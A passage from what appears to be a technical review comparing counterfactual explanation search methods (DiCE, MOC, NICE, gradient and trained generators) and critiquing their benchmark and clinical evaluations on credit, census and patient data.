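- A comment says that parents come from the fittest half of the population. The code actually sorts the population by its input values and takes the first half, so if glucose is the first column, the parents are the candidates with the lowest glucose.
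- The user can set a weight for diversity, but the loss has no diversity term.
- The user can also choose settings for the pruning step, but this method never runs it.

The mutation error probably matters most. Each input in a new candidate has a 20% chance of mutating. With 55 numerical inputs, new candidates would have an average of 11 at the population minimum, and would rarely beat the real records the search began with. The tutorial's results are consistent with this, although its model has only two numerical inputs. For the 27-year-old, three of the four counterfactuals from the genetic search are identical to records the k-d tree method found in the data.

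These details also help explain why Brughmans and colleagues found, as described earlier, that DiCE's genetic search changed about 74% of inputs on average. Real patients differ from one another in most inputs, and this version has no efficient way to restore the original values. A benchmark that uses this code tests one implementation, so its result may not hold for genetic search in general.

### Searching for trade-offs

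GeCo and DiCE combine several criteria into one number, so someone has to choose the weights. MOC avoids this by treating validity, distance, number of changes and plausibility as separate objectives. It measures plausibility by the distance to the nearest real records.

Dandl and colleagues describe four ways to create MOC's starting population. The simplest draws random values and then resets some inputs to the patient's own. The second resets important inputs less often, judging importance by how much the patient's score varies when only that input moves across its range. The invented patient's score can vary by 8.0 with glucose, 3.0 with BMI and 2.0 with pressure, so most starting candidates would change glucose. The third draws numerical values from within one standard deviation of the patient's, and the fourth starts from real records.

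After crossover and mutation, MOC randomly resets some inputs to their original values to limit the number of changes. Its selection step comes from NSGA-II, a general-purpose genetic algorithm. The step first keeps the candidates that no other dominates, then those that only the first group dominates, and so on. If only part of a group fits, it keeps the candidates with fewer close neighbours. MOC measures closeness in the input values as well as in the objectives, which favours diversity. It stops after a set number of generations or when the Pareto set no longer improves, and returns every non-dominated candidate from the whole run.

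This approach can keep candidates that are still above the risk threshold. Of the eleven candidates in the worked generation, three are non-dominated on distance, number of changes and how far the score remains above the threshold: glucose 6.1 alone, glucose 5.7 alone, and glucose 5.9 with BMI 27. Only the last is low risk. MOC has an option to penalise candidates that miss the target by more than a set amount, which should be on when the explanation is for a patient.

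Doyle-Finch and Freitas instead rank the criteria by priority, starting with validity. Their search considers a less important criterion only when the more important ones do not separate two candidates. This needs no weights, and a candidate that leaves the prediction unchanged cannot make up for it by being very close to the original case. *Robust Counterfactual Explanations under Model Multiplicity Using Multi-Objective Optimization* (2025) applies multi-objective search to a different problem, finding counterfactuals that hold across several models.

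### Searching real records

The searches described so far mostly construct synthetic counterfactuals. Google's What-If Tool instead returns a native one, the nearest real record with a different predicted class. Dandl and colleagues' version can return several such records.

DiCE offers a similar search through a k-d tree, an index that splits the records on one input at a time so that a program can find near neighbours without checking every record. The base code from InterpretML builds this tree from unscaled values, so the units affect which patient is nearest. Suppose one low-risk patient has the invented patient's BMI, a glucose of 5.4 and a pressure of 130, and another has the invented patient's BMI and pressure but a glucose of 4.2. The MAD distances are 3.2 and 4.6, so the first patient is closer. In raw units the distances are about 10.1 and 2.3, so DiCE would choose the second.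 If the hospital recorded glucose in mg/dL, the distances would be about 22 and 41, and DiCE would choose the first. Anyone using this method on laboratory data should scale the inputs beforehand.

Even a few limits set by the user can also leave few or no real records to use as counterfactuals. When the tutorial kept the 27-year-old's marital status, race and sex fixed, the k-d tree method found one counterfactual instead of the four requested. When the tutorial required an age of 30 to 50 and a working week of 40 to 60 hours, the method found none. A hospital with a few hundred patients and many fixed inputs is likely to have the same problem.

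NICE uses a real record as a source of values. It finds the most similar patient in the other class whom the model classified correctly, so it needs to know patients' actual outcomes as well as their predictions. It then copies that patient's values into the original record one at a time:

1. Try each differing input separately, replacing the patient's value with the neighbour's.
2. Keep the best replacement, judged by a reward for sparsity, proximity or plausibility.
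3. If the prediction has changed, stop. Otherwise, repeat with the remaining inputs.

The invented neighbour from earlier has a glucose of 5.2, a BMI of 24 and a pressure of 118. Copying its glucose gives a score of 0.76, copying its BMI gives 1.1 and copying its pressure gives 1.36. Only the glucose change is enough to change the prediction, so NICE would stop with glucose at 5.2. If the neighbour's glucose were 5.6, no single replacement would be enough. If NICE chose the feature that lowered the score most at each step, it would then copy glucose (1.08) and then BMI (0.38).

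NICE always finds a counterfactual once it has found a neighbour, because copying all of the neighbour's values reproduces a record that the model already places in the desired class. It also takes little compute, since a model with 55 inputs needs at most 1,540 predictions after the neighbour is found. But NICE can only change an input to the neighbour's value, so it cannot suggest lowering glucose to 5.4 if the neighbour has 5.2.

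### The privacy cost of real records

A native counterfactual is a real patient's record, so it shows one patient's data to another. Displaying only the changes does not prevent this, because the unlisted values match the reader's own and the reader can reconstruct the full record. DiCE's tutorial also prints each record's row number in the dataset.

Glucose, BMI and blood pressure would rarely identify anyone, but a record with dozens of inputs, including age, a rare diagnosis and recent treatment, might. The main danger is probably that someone who already knows part of the record, such as a relative or colleague, could recognise the patient and learn the rest. Showing an explanation to a treating team that already has access to the data is less risky than printing it or putting it on a public website.

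Synthetic counterfactuals reduce the risk of exposing patient records but do not always remove it. NICE may return a record in which most of the changed values come from one neighbour. DiCE's genetic search can return training records unchanged, as it did in the tutorial, and MOC can also start its search from real records. A hospital can check for this by comparing each counterfactual with its data before showing it to anyone.

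Searches that use only predictions and ranges avoid the problem, since they have no records to copy. DiCE can run without the full dataset for this reason, but the k-d tree is then unavailable and the random method skips its pruning step, so the random method's explanations will tend to include more unnecessary changes.

### Gradient search and exact solvers

A gradient search uses the slope of the model's score to change all the inputs at once. It starts from a record, calculates how the total loss would respond to a tiny change in each input, moves all the inputs a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. The methods of Wachter and colleagues and of Mothilal and colleagues work this way, with the losses given earlier. By default, the TensorFlow version of DiCE takes between 500 and 5,000 steps and stops when the loss barely changes.

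For the invented patient, the prediction loss pushes glucose, BMI and blood pressure down from the start, glucose fastest. The distance term has to push BMI and blood pressure back to their original values. Small steps seldom land exactly on those values, so the program has to round and prune its results.

Gradient search does not work for tree models. Suppose a decision tree predicts high risk whenever glucose is at least 6.0 and BMI is at least 30. Lowering the invented patient's glucose from 6.5 changes nothing until it falls below 6.0, where the prediction jumps. The slope is zero everywhere except at the jump, where it does not exist, so the search has no direction to follow. Random forests and XGBoost combine many such trees and have the same problem. Gradient search therefore cannot be used on many clinical models, including the readmission models in Emekçi's thesis.

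It can also be slow. In DiCE's introductory tutorial, finding four counterfactuals for one person took 94 seconds with a TensorFlow network and about 8 seconds with a PyTorch one. Random search took under half a second to find two counterfactuals for another person, with a random forest as the model.

DiCE's four methods also respond to different settings, so changing a weight may have no effect:

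| DiCE method | Distance weight | Sparsity weight | Diversity weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Ignored | Ignored | Ignored |
| Genetic | Used | Used | Documented as used, but missing from the loss |
| k-d tree | Ignored | Used | Ignored |
| Gradient | Used | Ignored | Used |

Exact solvers need even more access to the model. MACE, which GeCo's researchers used for comparison, translates the model and the user's rules into one logical formula, then repeatedly calls a general-purpose solver to find the closest record that satisfies it. MACE can handle trees, but the solver often takes many minutes per explanation. The closest record will also have almost no margin, for the reason Virgolin and Fracaros proved.

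### Train once, then explain quickly

Every method described so far starts a new search for each patient. Another approach does most of the computation in advance by training a second model to produce counterfactuals.

MCCE, the method of Redelmeier and colleagues, learns how inputs vary together by fitting a chain of decision trees. Each tree predicts one input from those before it, and the chain begins with the inputs that cannot change and the class that the model assigns. For a new patient, MCCE draws many records with the same age and sex and the desired class. It discards any that the model does not place in that class and returns the one with the fewest changes, using distance to break ties. Because each drawn value depends on the earlier ones, a lower BMI will usually come with a lower blood pressure. But a draw would keep BMI at exactly 31 or pressure at exactly 140 only by chance,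 so most draws for the invented patient would change all three inputs.

Reinforcement learning trains a network by trial and error. The network receives a record and a desired prediction and proposes an altered record. It earns a reward when the clinical model gives that prediction for the altered record, and the reward shrinks if the changes are large or numerous. Training needs only the clinical model's predictions, so the method also works for tree models. The trained network produces an explanation in one pass, but each result still needs checking with the clinical model because the network can be wrong about an unusual patient.

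DiCE also includes a method based on a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress records and rebuild them. With this method, the user can require an input to change in only one direction, or to rise when its cause rises.

Training a second model in advance makes sense for a service that explains thousands of predictions a day, but a clinic that explains ten a week may never save as much computing time as the training took. The second model may also need retraining when the clinical model is updated, because it was trained to produce counterfactuals for the old version. The 2026 consensus-driven generator described earlier addresses this problem by learning from many plausible models at once.

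### What each design should do well

The table lists the strengths and weaknesses expected from each design, but benchmark results could differ. For example, random search may do better than expected on a model with few inputs, and a genetic search may do worse because of a programming error.

| Family | Access needed | Expected strengths | Expected weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random search (DiCE) | Predictions and input ranges | Speed, validity when there are few inputs | Unnecessary changes, implausible values |
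| Growing Spheres | Predictions and a common scale | Short distances when there are few inputs | Little margin, many changed inputs, implausible records |
| Genetic search from the patient (GeCo) | Predictions and input values from real records | Few changes, validity, compliance with the user's rules | Many predictions per patient |
| Genetic search from real records (DiCE) | Predictions and full records | Validity, plausibility | Many changed inputs, copies of real records |
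| Multi-objective search (MOC) | Predictions and full records | A choice of trade-offs, plausibility | Long lists that include invalid records |
| Nearest real record (What-If, k-d tree) | Predictions and full records | Complete validity, plausibility | Many changed inputs, no answer under strict limits, loss of privacy |
| Copying from a neighbour (NICE) | Predictions, full records and actual outcomes | Validity, few changes, speed | Little choice of values, some loss of privacy |
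| Gradient search (Wachter and colleagues, original DiCE) | The model's slopes | Short distances, and diversity in DiCE | Unusable for tree models, slow, many tiny changes before pruning |
| Exact solver (MACE) | The model's full code | The shortest distance | Very slow, almost no margin |
| Trained generator (MCCE, reinforcement learning) | Predictions and full records | Speed after training, plausibility for MCCE | Many changed numerical inputs for MCCE, retraining after model updates |

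## Which search methods score best on standard test data?

Researchers usually test these search methods on a few public datasets about income and credit. Adult Census has about 48,800 people from the 1994 US census, and the model predicts whether each earns more than $50,000 a year. German Credit has 1,000 loan applicants, Give Me Some Credit has 150,000 borrowers, and HELOC has about 10,500 homeowners who applied for a line of credit. None of these datasets concerns health, but several groups have run the same methods on them, so readers can compare their results.

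In these comparisons, DiCE's random search changes far fewer inputs than its genetic search. Most other rankings depend on the dataset, the model and how the researchers treated failures.

### Random, genetic and k-d tree search

In *Multi-Granular Evaluation of Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, Yuan, McAreavey and colleagues (2024) compared three DiCE searches with a reinforcement learning method from another library, Alibi. They trained XGBoost models on Adult Census and German Credit and used each method to search for five counterfactuals per person. In each dataset they held four inputs fixed, such as sex and race in the census data. They counted a method as successful for a person if at least one of the five was valid.

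| Method | Adult: validity | Adult: changes | German: validity | German: changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiCE random | 76% | 5.4 | 100% | 1.8 |
| DiCE genetic | 76% | 10.8 | 100% | 11.9 |
| DiCE k-d tree | 76% | 10.9 | 100% | 12.2 |
| Reinforcement learning | 96.5% | 3.1 | 100% | 2.7 |

At equal validity, random search made half as many changes as genetic search on the census data and less than a sixth as many on the credit data. It was also faster, taking about 0.2 seconds per person on both datasets, while genetic search took 0.7 seconds on the census data and 2.6 seconds on the credit data.

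The direction of this result is probably right, but the "changes" can't all be plain counts of inputs. The census table has 12 inputs and the researchers fixed four, so a method that left those four alone could change at most eight. One likely cause is one-hot encoding, which gives each category its own column. Yuan and colleagues also report the share of categorical values that differ, and on the census data the two measures agree only if the program counted 53 columns instead of eight categorical inputs. Changing one category flips two columns, so the 5.4 for random search probably means about 2.7 categorical inputs. Numerical changes add almost nothing to the score because it uses the scaled size of each change.

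Even if halved, the genetic search score would mean that more than five categories changed, when only four were free to change. On German Credit, the published figures imply that genetic search changed an average of 10.9 of the 13 categorical inputs, although the researchers had fixed three of them, leaving only 10 free to change.

Another measure in the same paper suggests an error in handling categories. Yuan and colleagues measured the distance from each counterfactual to the nearest real record. This distance should be 0 for the k-d tree search, which returns real records, but they report 8.000 on Adult Census and 13.000 on German Credit. These values equal the numbers of categorical inputs in the two datasets, so the program probably treated every category as a mismatch, perhaps because it compared text labels with numerical codes. A similar fault in the comparison with the original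 record would inflate the number of changes for the k-d tree and genetic searches.

Random search's distances are only 1.9 and 2.7, which would be impossible if the program had also mismatched all of random search's categories. Yuan and colleagues' conclusion that random search stays closest to the data is therefore unreliable.

Their printed examples are easier to check. For one typical and one unusual German Credit applicant, the ten counterfactuals from genetic search change seven or eight inputs each, averaging 7.2. The ten from random search change an average of 1.4, but one of them is identical to the applicant's original record, so it can't have changed the prediction. The random search list for a typical person in the census data also includes an unchanged record. Such a record lowers the average number of changes, but it doesn't lower the validity score as long as one of the other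 four counterfactuals in the list changes the prediction.

### Two earlier comparisons

Geada, Teofili and colleagues (2021), in *TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit*, compared their own search with DiCE and Alibi on HELOC, which has 23 numerical inputs, requesting one counterfactual for each of 20 applicants. For an XGBoost model, random search changed about 1.7 inputs on average, their own method 12, k-d tree search 16 and genetic search 20. The order was the same for a neural network. For the neural network, a gradient search in the style of Wachter and colleagues changed all 23 inputs for every applicant.

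The test was small and favoured random search in two ways. Geada and colleagues chose applicants whose predictions had a confidence of 0.55 to 0.75, so most were near the decision threshold and a single change could often reverse the prediction. They also note that random search does better when the user requests only one counterfactual.

Samoilescu, Van Looveren and Klaise (2021), in *Model-agnostic and Scalable Counterfactual Explanations via Reinforcement Learning*, ran a much larger test of the reinforcement learning method that Yuan and colleagues later used. It covered five datasets, five kinds of model and up to 1,000 cases per dataset, with a limit of ten seconds per case. These are the results for Adult Census:

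| Method | Validity | Categorical inputs changed | Numerical distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiCE random | 99.9% | 5% | 1.76 |
| DiCE genetic | 33.9% | 18% | 0.09 |
| Nearest real record | 91.0% | 20% | 0.39 |
| LORE | 18.1% | 9% | 0.11 |
| Reinforcement learning | 98.6% | 11% | 0.19 |

Random search changed the fewest categorical inputs but changed the numerical inputs by far the most. The same pattern appears in the examples from Yuan and colleagues. For a man with a capital gain of $2,174, four of the five random counterfactuals raise it to between $19,004 and $75,157. Counting changed inputs does not measure the size of these changes.

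The validity of genetic search is less certain. Samoilescu and colleagues measured 34%, but Yuan and colleagues found 76% on Adult Census and 100% on German Credit. Samoilescu and colleagues attribute their low figure to the search's objective, which adds up several terms and can favour a close record over one that changes the prediction. The time limit or an older version of DiCE may also have contributed.

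### Does genetic search copy its neighbours?

In Yuan and colleagues' results, genetic and k-d tree search have nearly the same scores. Their average numerical changes are identical to three decimal places on both datasets. This may well be because DiCE's genetic search starts from the training records that the k-d tree finds and then changes them very little.

The source code for DiCE makes this plausible. With 20 inputs, as in German Credit, restoring one input to its original value improves the loss by 0.01, plus any gain from a shorter distance. The search treats an improvement of 0.01 or less as no progress, so it can stop before it has removed all the unnecessary changes. With 12 inputs, restoring one improves the loss by about 0.017, which counts as progress.

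Samoilescu and colleagues' results also support this explanation for categorical inputs. On the four datasets with such inputs, genetic search changed 18%, 56%, 45% and 23% of categorical values, and using the nearest real record changed 20%, 53%, 45% and 22%.

The results for numerical inputs don't fit this pattern. On two of those datasets, genetic search changed the numerical inputs about twice as much as the nearest real record did, and on Adult Census it changed them less than a quarter as much. In the HELOC test, its counterfactuals were about five times as far from the applicant as the k-d tree's (3.25 against 0.61), though a search that barely changed the inputs would have scored about the same as the k-d tree.

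An example from Yuan and colleagues also suggests that genetic search does more than copy real records. For the typical person in the census data, the k-d tree found no real record that met the limits, while genetic search found five counterfactuals that changed between two and four inputs each. Genetic search can do this because it replaces the fixed inputs in each starting record with the person's own values.

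Two features of the code could explain why the numbers move away from those of the neighbours. The mutation error described in the previous section sends mutated values to the bottom of the range. The code also calculates each input's distance weight by dividing 1 by the input's MAD and rounding to two decimal places, so an input with a MAD above 200 gets a weight of zero and the search can change it by any amount without penalty. This probably applies to loan amounts, and would apply to a platelet count recorded per microlitre.

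The starting records therefore probably explain why genetic search changes so many inputs, particularly categorical ones. They don't fully explain the near-identical scores, which may be partly due to the error in handling categories.

### Redundancy in the CARLA benchmark

Pawelczyk and colleagues tested 11 methods in their 2021 CARLA benchmark and reported redundancy, the number of changes that a user could undo one at a time, beside the success rate. These are some of their results for a neural network:

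| Method | Adult: redundancy | Adult: success | Give Me Some Credit: redundancy | Give Me Some Credit: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AR-LIME | 0.00 | 28% | 0.00 | 7% |
| DiCE (gradient version) | 0.53 | 100% | 0.58 | 100% |
| Growing Spheres | 3.77 | 100% | 6.64 | 100% |
| Wachter and colleagues' method | 4.45 | 50% | 6.56 | 100% |
| FACE | 5.11 | 100% | 9.00 | 100% |
| CLUE | 8.05 | 100% | 9.39 | 93% |

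AR-LIME has a perfect redundancy score but fails to find a valid counterfactual for most people. It replaces the network with a linear approximation around each person and finds the smallest change that flips the approximation's prediction, but that change often doesn't flip the network's prediction.

Among the methods that always succeeded, DiCE was clearly the best on this measure, probably in part because of its pruning step. Running the same pruning on every method's output would show how much of the gap comes from the search.

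CLUE compresses the record with an autoencoder, searches among the compressed versions and rebuilds a full record from the result. Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest that such methods change so many inputs because the rebuilding is imprecise. FACE follows a path through real records and returns one of them, so it also tends to change many inputs, as native counterfactuals do.

Growing Spheres and DiCE's random search both sample at random but gave very different results, so a finding about one random search method may not hold for another.

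A method's scores also depend on the model it explains. When Pawelczyk and colleagues replaced the neural network with logistic regression on Adult Census, the success rate of Wachter and colleagues' method rose from 50% to 100%, and its redundancy fell from 4.45 to 1.67.

No method tested was best on every measure. Growing Spheres was the fastest, at about 0.01 seconds per counterfactual. On Adult Census, it also changed inputs that should stay fixed, such as age and sex, less often than DiCE (0.09 against 0.17 changes per counterfactual).

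### No overall winner

*A Framework and Benchmarking Study for Counterfactual Generating Methods on Tabular Data* (Mazzine and Martens, 2021) tested ten methods on 22 public datasets, using them to explain 3,925 predictions from neural networks with one hidden layer. The best method depended on the measure. CADEX, a gradient method, found a valid counterfactual most often, in 90% of cases. Growing Spheres gave the shortest Euclidean distances, and SEDC and SynAS tied for changing the fewest inputs.

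They then repeated the ranking and counted only realistic records, which kept numerical values within the observed range and had exactly one active column for each categorical input. On five datasets with both numerical and categorical inputs, including Adult Census and German Credit, Growing Spheres fell from the best average rank for distance (2.2) to joint last (6.0).

A rank of 6.0 means that a method almost never produced a realistic record. If only one of ten methods succeeds, the other nine share places 2 to 10, which average 6. Some of Growing Spheres' short distances probably came from impossible values, such as 0.4 for "married". Only CADEX stood out on these datasets after the check, with an average rank of 3.2 for distance.

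### Averages that leave out failures

Sparsity and distance are usually averaged over valid counterfactuals only. Samoilescu and colleagues explain why this can favor search methods that fail on hard cases. People far from the decision threshold need larger changes, and a method that finds no valid counterfactual for them leaves them out of its average.

In this invented example, three programs each try to explain predictions for the same five people. The numbers are inputs changed.

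| Person | Program X | Program Y | Program Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | Failed | Failed |
| 5 | 5 | Failed | Failed |
| **Validity** | 100% | 60% | 60% |
| **Average over valid results** | 2.6 | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| **Average over people 1 to 3** | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.0 |

X is at least as good as Y for every person, but its average is worse because it includes the two hard cases, which Y failed to solve. When the averages include only the people for whom all three programs succeeded, X scores better than Y.

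That comparison has its own bias, which Samoilescu and colleagues also describe. Z changes only one input, so it looks best on the shared cases, which leave out the two people for whom one change was not enough.

The published results show the same effect. In the Adult Census test by Samoilescu and colleagues, LORE and two versions of DiCE's genetic search had the three shortest numerical distances, but their validity was 18%, 34% and 51%. Every other method had validity of at least 90%. They therefore compare their own method mainly with DiCE's random search and the nearest real record, which had similar validity on most datasets.

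Mazzine and Martens give another example. On numerical datasets, SynAS left more inputs unchanged than SEDC (88% against 77%), but it found 272 fewer counterfactuals, and SEDC ranked higher once failures were counted. The same problem occurs with time series. *Multi-SpaCE* (2025) notes that Glacier's good proximity score on a heartbeat dataset covers only the 17% of its counterfactuals that were valid.

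Adding the failures back into the average doesn't solve the problem, because a program that stops early returns a record close to the original, which improves its distance score. *FCA-Guided Counterfactual Explanations for Multi-Modal Breast Cancer Diagnosis* (2026) reports this for DiCE and compensates by multiplying each method's proximity score by its validity.

### Reporting results fairly

One fair measure is the share of all people who get a valid counterfactual within a given number of changes. It needs no average over successes, because a failure simply never counts. These are the shares for the invented programs:

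| Changes allowed | Program X | Program Y | Program Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 20% | 60% |
| 2 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 4 | 80% | 60% | 60% |
| 5 | 100% | 60% | 60% |

A single average can't show all the differences between the methods. Z is the best choice for a user who will accept only one change, X is the best choice for a user who needs an answer for everyone, and Y is never better than X.

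*Relax* (Chen, Silvestri and colleagues, 2021) similarly limits how many inputs each method may change and plots validity against the number actually changed. Its reinforcement learning method did best under strict limits, but LORE and others sometimes matched or passed it under looser ones. Because the limit can affect which method scores best, papers should report results for several limits.

Mazzine and Martens instead rank the programs for each person and give every failure the worst rank. For the invented programs, the average ranks are 1.6 for X, 1.9 for Z and 2.5 for Y. This puts X ahead of Y, as it should, but ranks don't show how large the differences are. X makes four or five changes for the last two people, and its rank would be the same if it made 20.

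Whichever measure they use, researchers should also report validity and compare the search methods on the same people and the same model, with the same inputs held fixed.

### Newer benchmarks

In *CEL*, the largest recent comparison, Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues (2026) test 14 methods on 18 datasets, including Adult Census, German Credit, HELOC and Give Me Some Credit. They criticise CARLA for letting researchers vary the models, data preparation and constraints, and they fix all three. They split each dataset into five parts and test on each part in turn. Most of the methods that explain individual predictions had perfect validity, so comparing their averages is fairer than in many earlier studies.

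However, CEL doesn't show which kind of search is best. For classification it uses only logistic regression and neural networks, so it can't show how the methods perform on random forests or XGBoost. It also leaves out GeCo, MOC and NICE, and it treats DiCE as one method, although the DiCE searches behave very differently from one another.

Other 2026 papers mostly compare new generators with older methods. *PAR* (2026) tests a trained generator on Adult Census and two credit datasets. Some optimisation methods had slightly higher validity or changed slightly fewer inputs, but they usually took much longer. More plausible counterfactuals tended to lie farther from the original record.

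Researchers still average sparsity and proximity over only the valid counterfactuals. *FlowCF* (October 2026) does this, although it calculates validity over everyone it explains. Averaging this way matters little when every method succeeds, but it can reverse a ranking when one method fails for a third of people.

Repeating the 2024 comparison of the DiCE searches would take little computing time, since random search takes a fraction of a second per person. The repeat would need a corrected genetic search, a count of whole inputs, and a check that no returned record is identical to the original.

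## Which search methods score best on patient data?

The clinical studies do not settle which search method is best. Most use a single method, and those that compare several explain between two and sixty records. The clinical studies do support the general benchmarks' findings that methods that return a whole real record change many inputs and that pruning removes a large share of unnecessary changes.

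Three studies compare search methods. *Harder to mend than to break* covers heart disease and compares MOC, NICE and What-If. *FCA-Guided Counterfactual Explanations for Multi-Modal Breast Cancer Diagnosis*, from September 2026, tests a new method against four older ones. *SCGAN*, a 2023 preprint by Zhou, Islam and colleagues, compares DiCE with two trained generators on the Pima diabetes data.

Four other papers use one search method each. *LLM-Powered Prediction of Hyperglycemia and Discovery of Behavioral Treatment Pathways* (Mamun, Arefeen and colleagues, 2025) applies DiCE to a model that predicts high blood glucose after lunch. *Cross-Model Explainability Consistency in Hepatitis C Stage Classification* uses DiCE's random search. *Gallstone Classification Using Random Forest Optimized by Sand Cat Swarm Optimization Algorithm* (Sarker, Tiang and Nahid, 2025) uses DiCE to examine three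 gallstone predictions. *IMPACT* (Mohanty et al., 2025) uses a genetic search to lower the predicted risks of stroke and diabetes together.

| Condition | Data | Model accuracy | Records explained | Search methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 53,030 survey respondents | 66–69% | 2 | MOC, NICE, What-If |
| Breast cancer | 312 or 500 patients | 98% | 60 | New method, NICE, FACE, DiCE, Wachter-style |
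| Diabetes | 768 women | 83% | 5 | DiCE, two generators |
| High glucose after lunch | 159 lunches, 10 adults | 79% | Not stated | DiCE |
| Hepatitis C | 615 people | 95% | 3 queries, probably 2 patients | DiCE random |
| Gallstones | 319 people | 78% | 3 | DiCE |
| Stroke and diabetes | 5,110 and 768 people | 98% and 85% | 1 | Genetic |

### Genetic search against real records

The heart disease data come from an annual US survey in which adults report their own health and habits. The researchers drew a sample in which half the people had heart disease and trained three models at default settings: naive Bayes, a random forest and a support vector machine. They then explained the predictions for one non-smoker with a BMI of 23 who slept eight hours a night, and one smoker with a BMI of 34.5, diabetes and asthma who slept five. Each counterfactual had to bring the model's predicted probability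 of the opposite class to at least 0.7.

MOC, the multi-objective genetic search, changed the fewest inputs on average and stayed closest to the original records. What-If changed the most inputs, as one would expect of a method that returns whole real records. NICE came in between.

MOC's lead over NICE is less certain than it looks. The researchers describe a version of NICE that copied every possible combination of values from the nearest person in the other class and kept all those that changed the prediction. The usual version stops at the first combination that does so. For the invented patient and the neighbour with a glucose of 5.2, a BMI of 24 and a pressure of 118, five of the seven combinations give low risk: glucose alone, the three pairs, and all three together. Those five change 2.0 inputs on average, whereas the usual version would change only glucose.

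MOC's average distance and number of changes may make it look better than it is. Its Pareto set can contain records that lie close to the patient but never reach the target probability of 0.7. Any such records would have lowered both averages, and the researchers report no validity score.

The study's other main result is that moving from illness to health takes more changes than moving the other way. The summary supports this, but the discussion gives the opposite result ("a move from healthy to unhealthy requires changing more habits than the opposite") and then lists reasons why recovery takes more changes.

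In the invented model, a healthy person with a glucose of 5.0, a BMI of 22 and a blood pressure of 110 scores −0.9. Glucose alone would have to rise by 2.4 to make that person high risk, whereas a fall of just over 1.0 is enough to make the invented patient low risk. The change to high risk is larger only because the healthy person starts farther from the threshold. Two people can't show which change is generally larger, because a pair in which the patient started farther from the threshold would reverse the result.

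The tests compare 18 averages (three models, three search methods and two people), so the P values below 0.001 can show that these two people differ, but not that ill people differ from healthy ones in general. The researchers also conclude that the models' accuracy held up across search methods, which was guaranteed because a counterfactual search begins after training and cannot alter the model.

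### How the breast cancer study reached perfect validity

The breast cancer study has the best published scores. Its method uses formal concept analysis, which sorts patients into overlapping groups by the yes-or-no features they share and links neighbouring groups. The search finds a short path from the patient's group to a group in the other class and tries changing the inputs that differ along that path. It then prunes the result much as Shrink does. If three attempts fail, it copies values from the nearest real record in the target class.

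The researchers also ran the method with parts switched off. Every row below is an average over the same 60 cases.

| Method | Valid | Inputs changed |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 100% | 2.37 |
| Without the patient groups | 100% | 3.32 |
| Without pruning | 100% | 5.05 |
| Without either | 100% | 7.40 |
| NICE | 100% | 11.87 |
| FACE | 100% | 55.68 |
| Wachter-style search | 98% | 61.62 |

DiCE, the remaining competitor, changed the prediction in only a third of cases.

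The perfect validity comes from the fallback, which cannot fail. Validity stayed at 100% whichever part the researchers removed and under all 14 combinations of weights they tried, so it does not show how well the search works. The number of patients who needed the fallback would be more useful, but the study does not report it.

Pruning had the largest effect on sparsity. The method changed 113% more inputs without pruning and 40% more without the patient groups, yet the abstract calls the groups the primary driver of sparsity. The version without groups is a random search guided by feature importance, followed by pruning, and the number of inputs it changed was within one of the full method's.

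None of the competing methods got the same pruning. Testing each of NICE's 12 or so changes once would have taken about 12 predictions per patient, which the researchers put at about 7 milliseconds each. Until someone runs that test, the gap between 2.37 and 11.87 changes combines the effect of the search with the effect of the pruning.

The competing methods were also the researchers' own approximations. Their "DiCE" changes important inputs at random and is not the published library, whose random search did far better in the general benchmarks. Their FACE returns the nearest real record without following a path through the data. Their Wachter-style search estimates slopes on a random forest, which does not suit gradient search, and they acknowledge that its score does not represent the method fairly. The 33% for DiCE is therefore weak evidence of how well the library would work in a hospital.

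### Can the models be trusted?

A counterfactual can score perfectly and still explain a wrong or trivial prediction. In the breast cancer study, the prediction is close to trivial. The researchers labelled a patient high risk if she had stage III or IV disease, any affected lymph nodes, metastasis, or a tumour that was negative for all three receptors. The model's listed inputs include tumour stage, node stage, metastasis and the receptor results, so it could reach 98% accuracy by relearning the labelling rule.

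This also makes 2.37 look worse. Under the labelling rule, changing the node stage from N0 to N1 makes any low-risk patient high risk, so a perfect search on a perfect model would need only one change. From that explanation, an oncologist would learn only how the researchers defined high risk.

The inputs also include whether the patient has died and the number of days to death, which no one knows at diagnosis. The study calls its low-risk patients "benign", although everyone in the cohort has invasive breast cancer.

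The paper's sample sizes are also inconsistent. The text describes 312 patients with complete data, but a table lists 500, with 125 in the test set. The text describes 180 inputs, but the model uses 62. The classifier's scores come from 100 test patients and are possible only if 42 were high risk and the model missed two of them. The model would then have predicted low risk for 60 patients, which matches the number whose predictions the paper explains. Those 60 were therefore probably all the patients with a low-risk prediction, including two with high-risk cancer.

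The model in the heart disease study got about a third of its predictions wrong, on data where guessing would get half right. A person it wrongly flagged as having heart disease would still receive a valid counterfactual, with a short list of habits to change.

In the second part of their work, Zhou and colleagues used an even weaker model to predict from breast MRI scans whether a tumour would disappear after drug treatment. Its accuracy was 57.69%, or 15 correct predictions for 26 test patients. A version with fewer inputs got 20 right.

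Accuracy can also drop for new patients. The lunch model of Mamun and colleagues was right 79% of the time when the training and test lunches could come from the same ten people. When the researchers left one person out of training and tested on that person, accuracy fell to 60%. It rose to 69% when they added artificial training examples and two of the person's own lunches. A clinic would mostly explain predictions for people who were not in the training data, so the lower figures are the relevant ones.

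In the hepatitis C data, 88% of the people are healthy blood donors or close to it, so a model that classified everyone as healthy would be 88% accurate. DiCE explained a LightGBM model (similar to XGBoost) that was 95% accurate. The model correctly classified four of the six test patients with cirrhosis and three of the five with hepatitis.

### Trained generators on the diabetes data

The comparison by Zhou and colleagues is the only clinical test in which different kinds of search show a clear trade-off. Its two generators, CounteRGAN and the newer SCGAN, are each a pair of neural networks, in which one proposes altered records and the other is trained to tell them from real ones. SCGAN adds a term that rewards diversity and a training change meant to reduce the number of altered inputs. Each method produced 50 counterfactuals for each of five women without diabetes, and could change five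 of the eight inputs.

| Method | Valid | Inputs changed | Distance | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiCE | 96.8% | 2.11 | 0.481 | 15 seconds |
| CounteRGAN | 66.0% | 1.65 | 0.128 | 98 minutes |
| SCGAN, strong sparsity penalty | 92.0% | 1.62 | 0.144 | 59 minutes |
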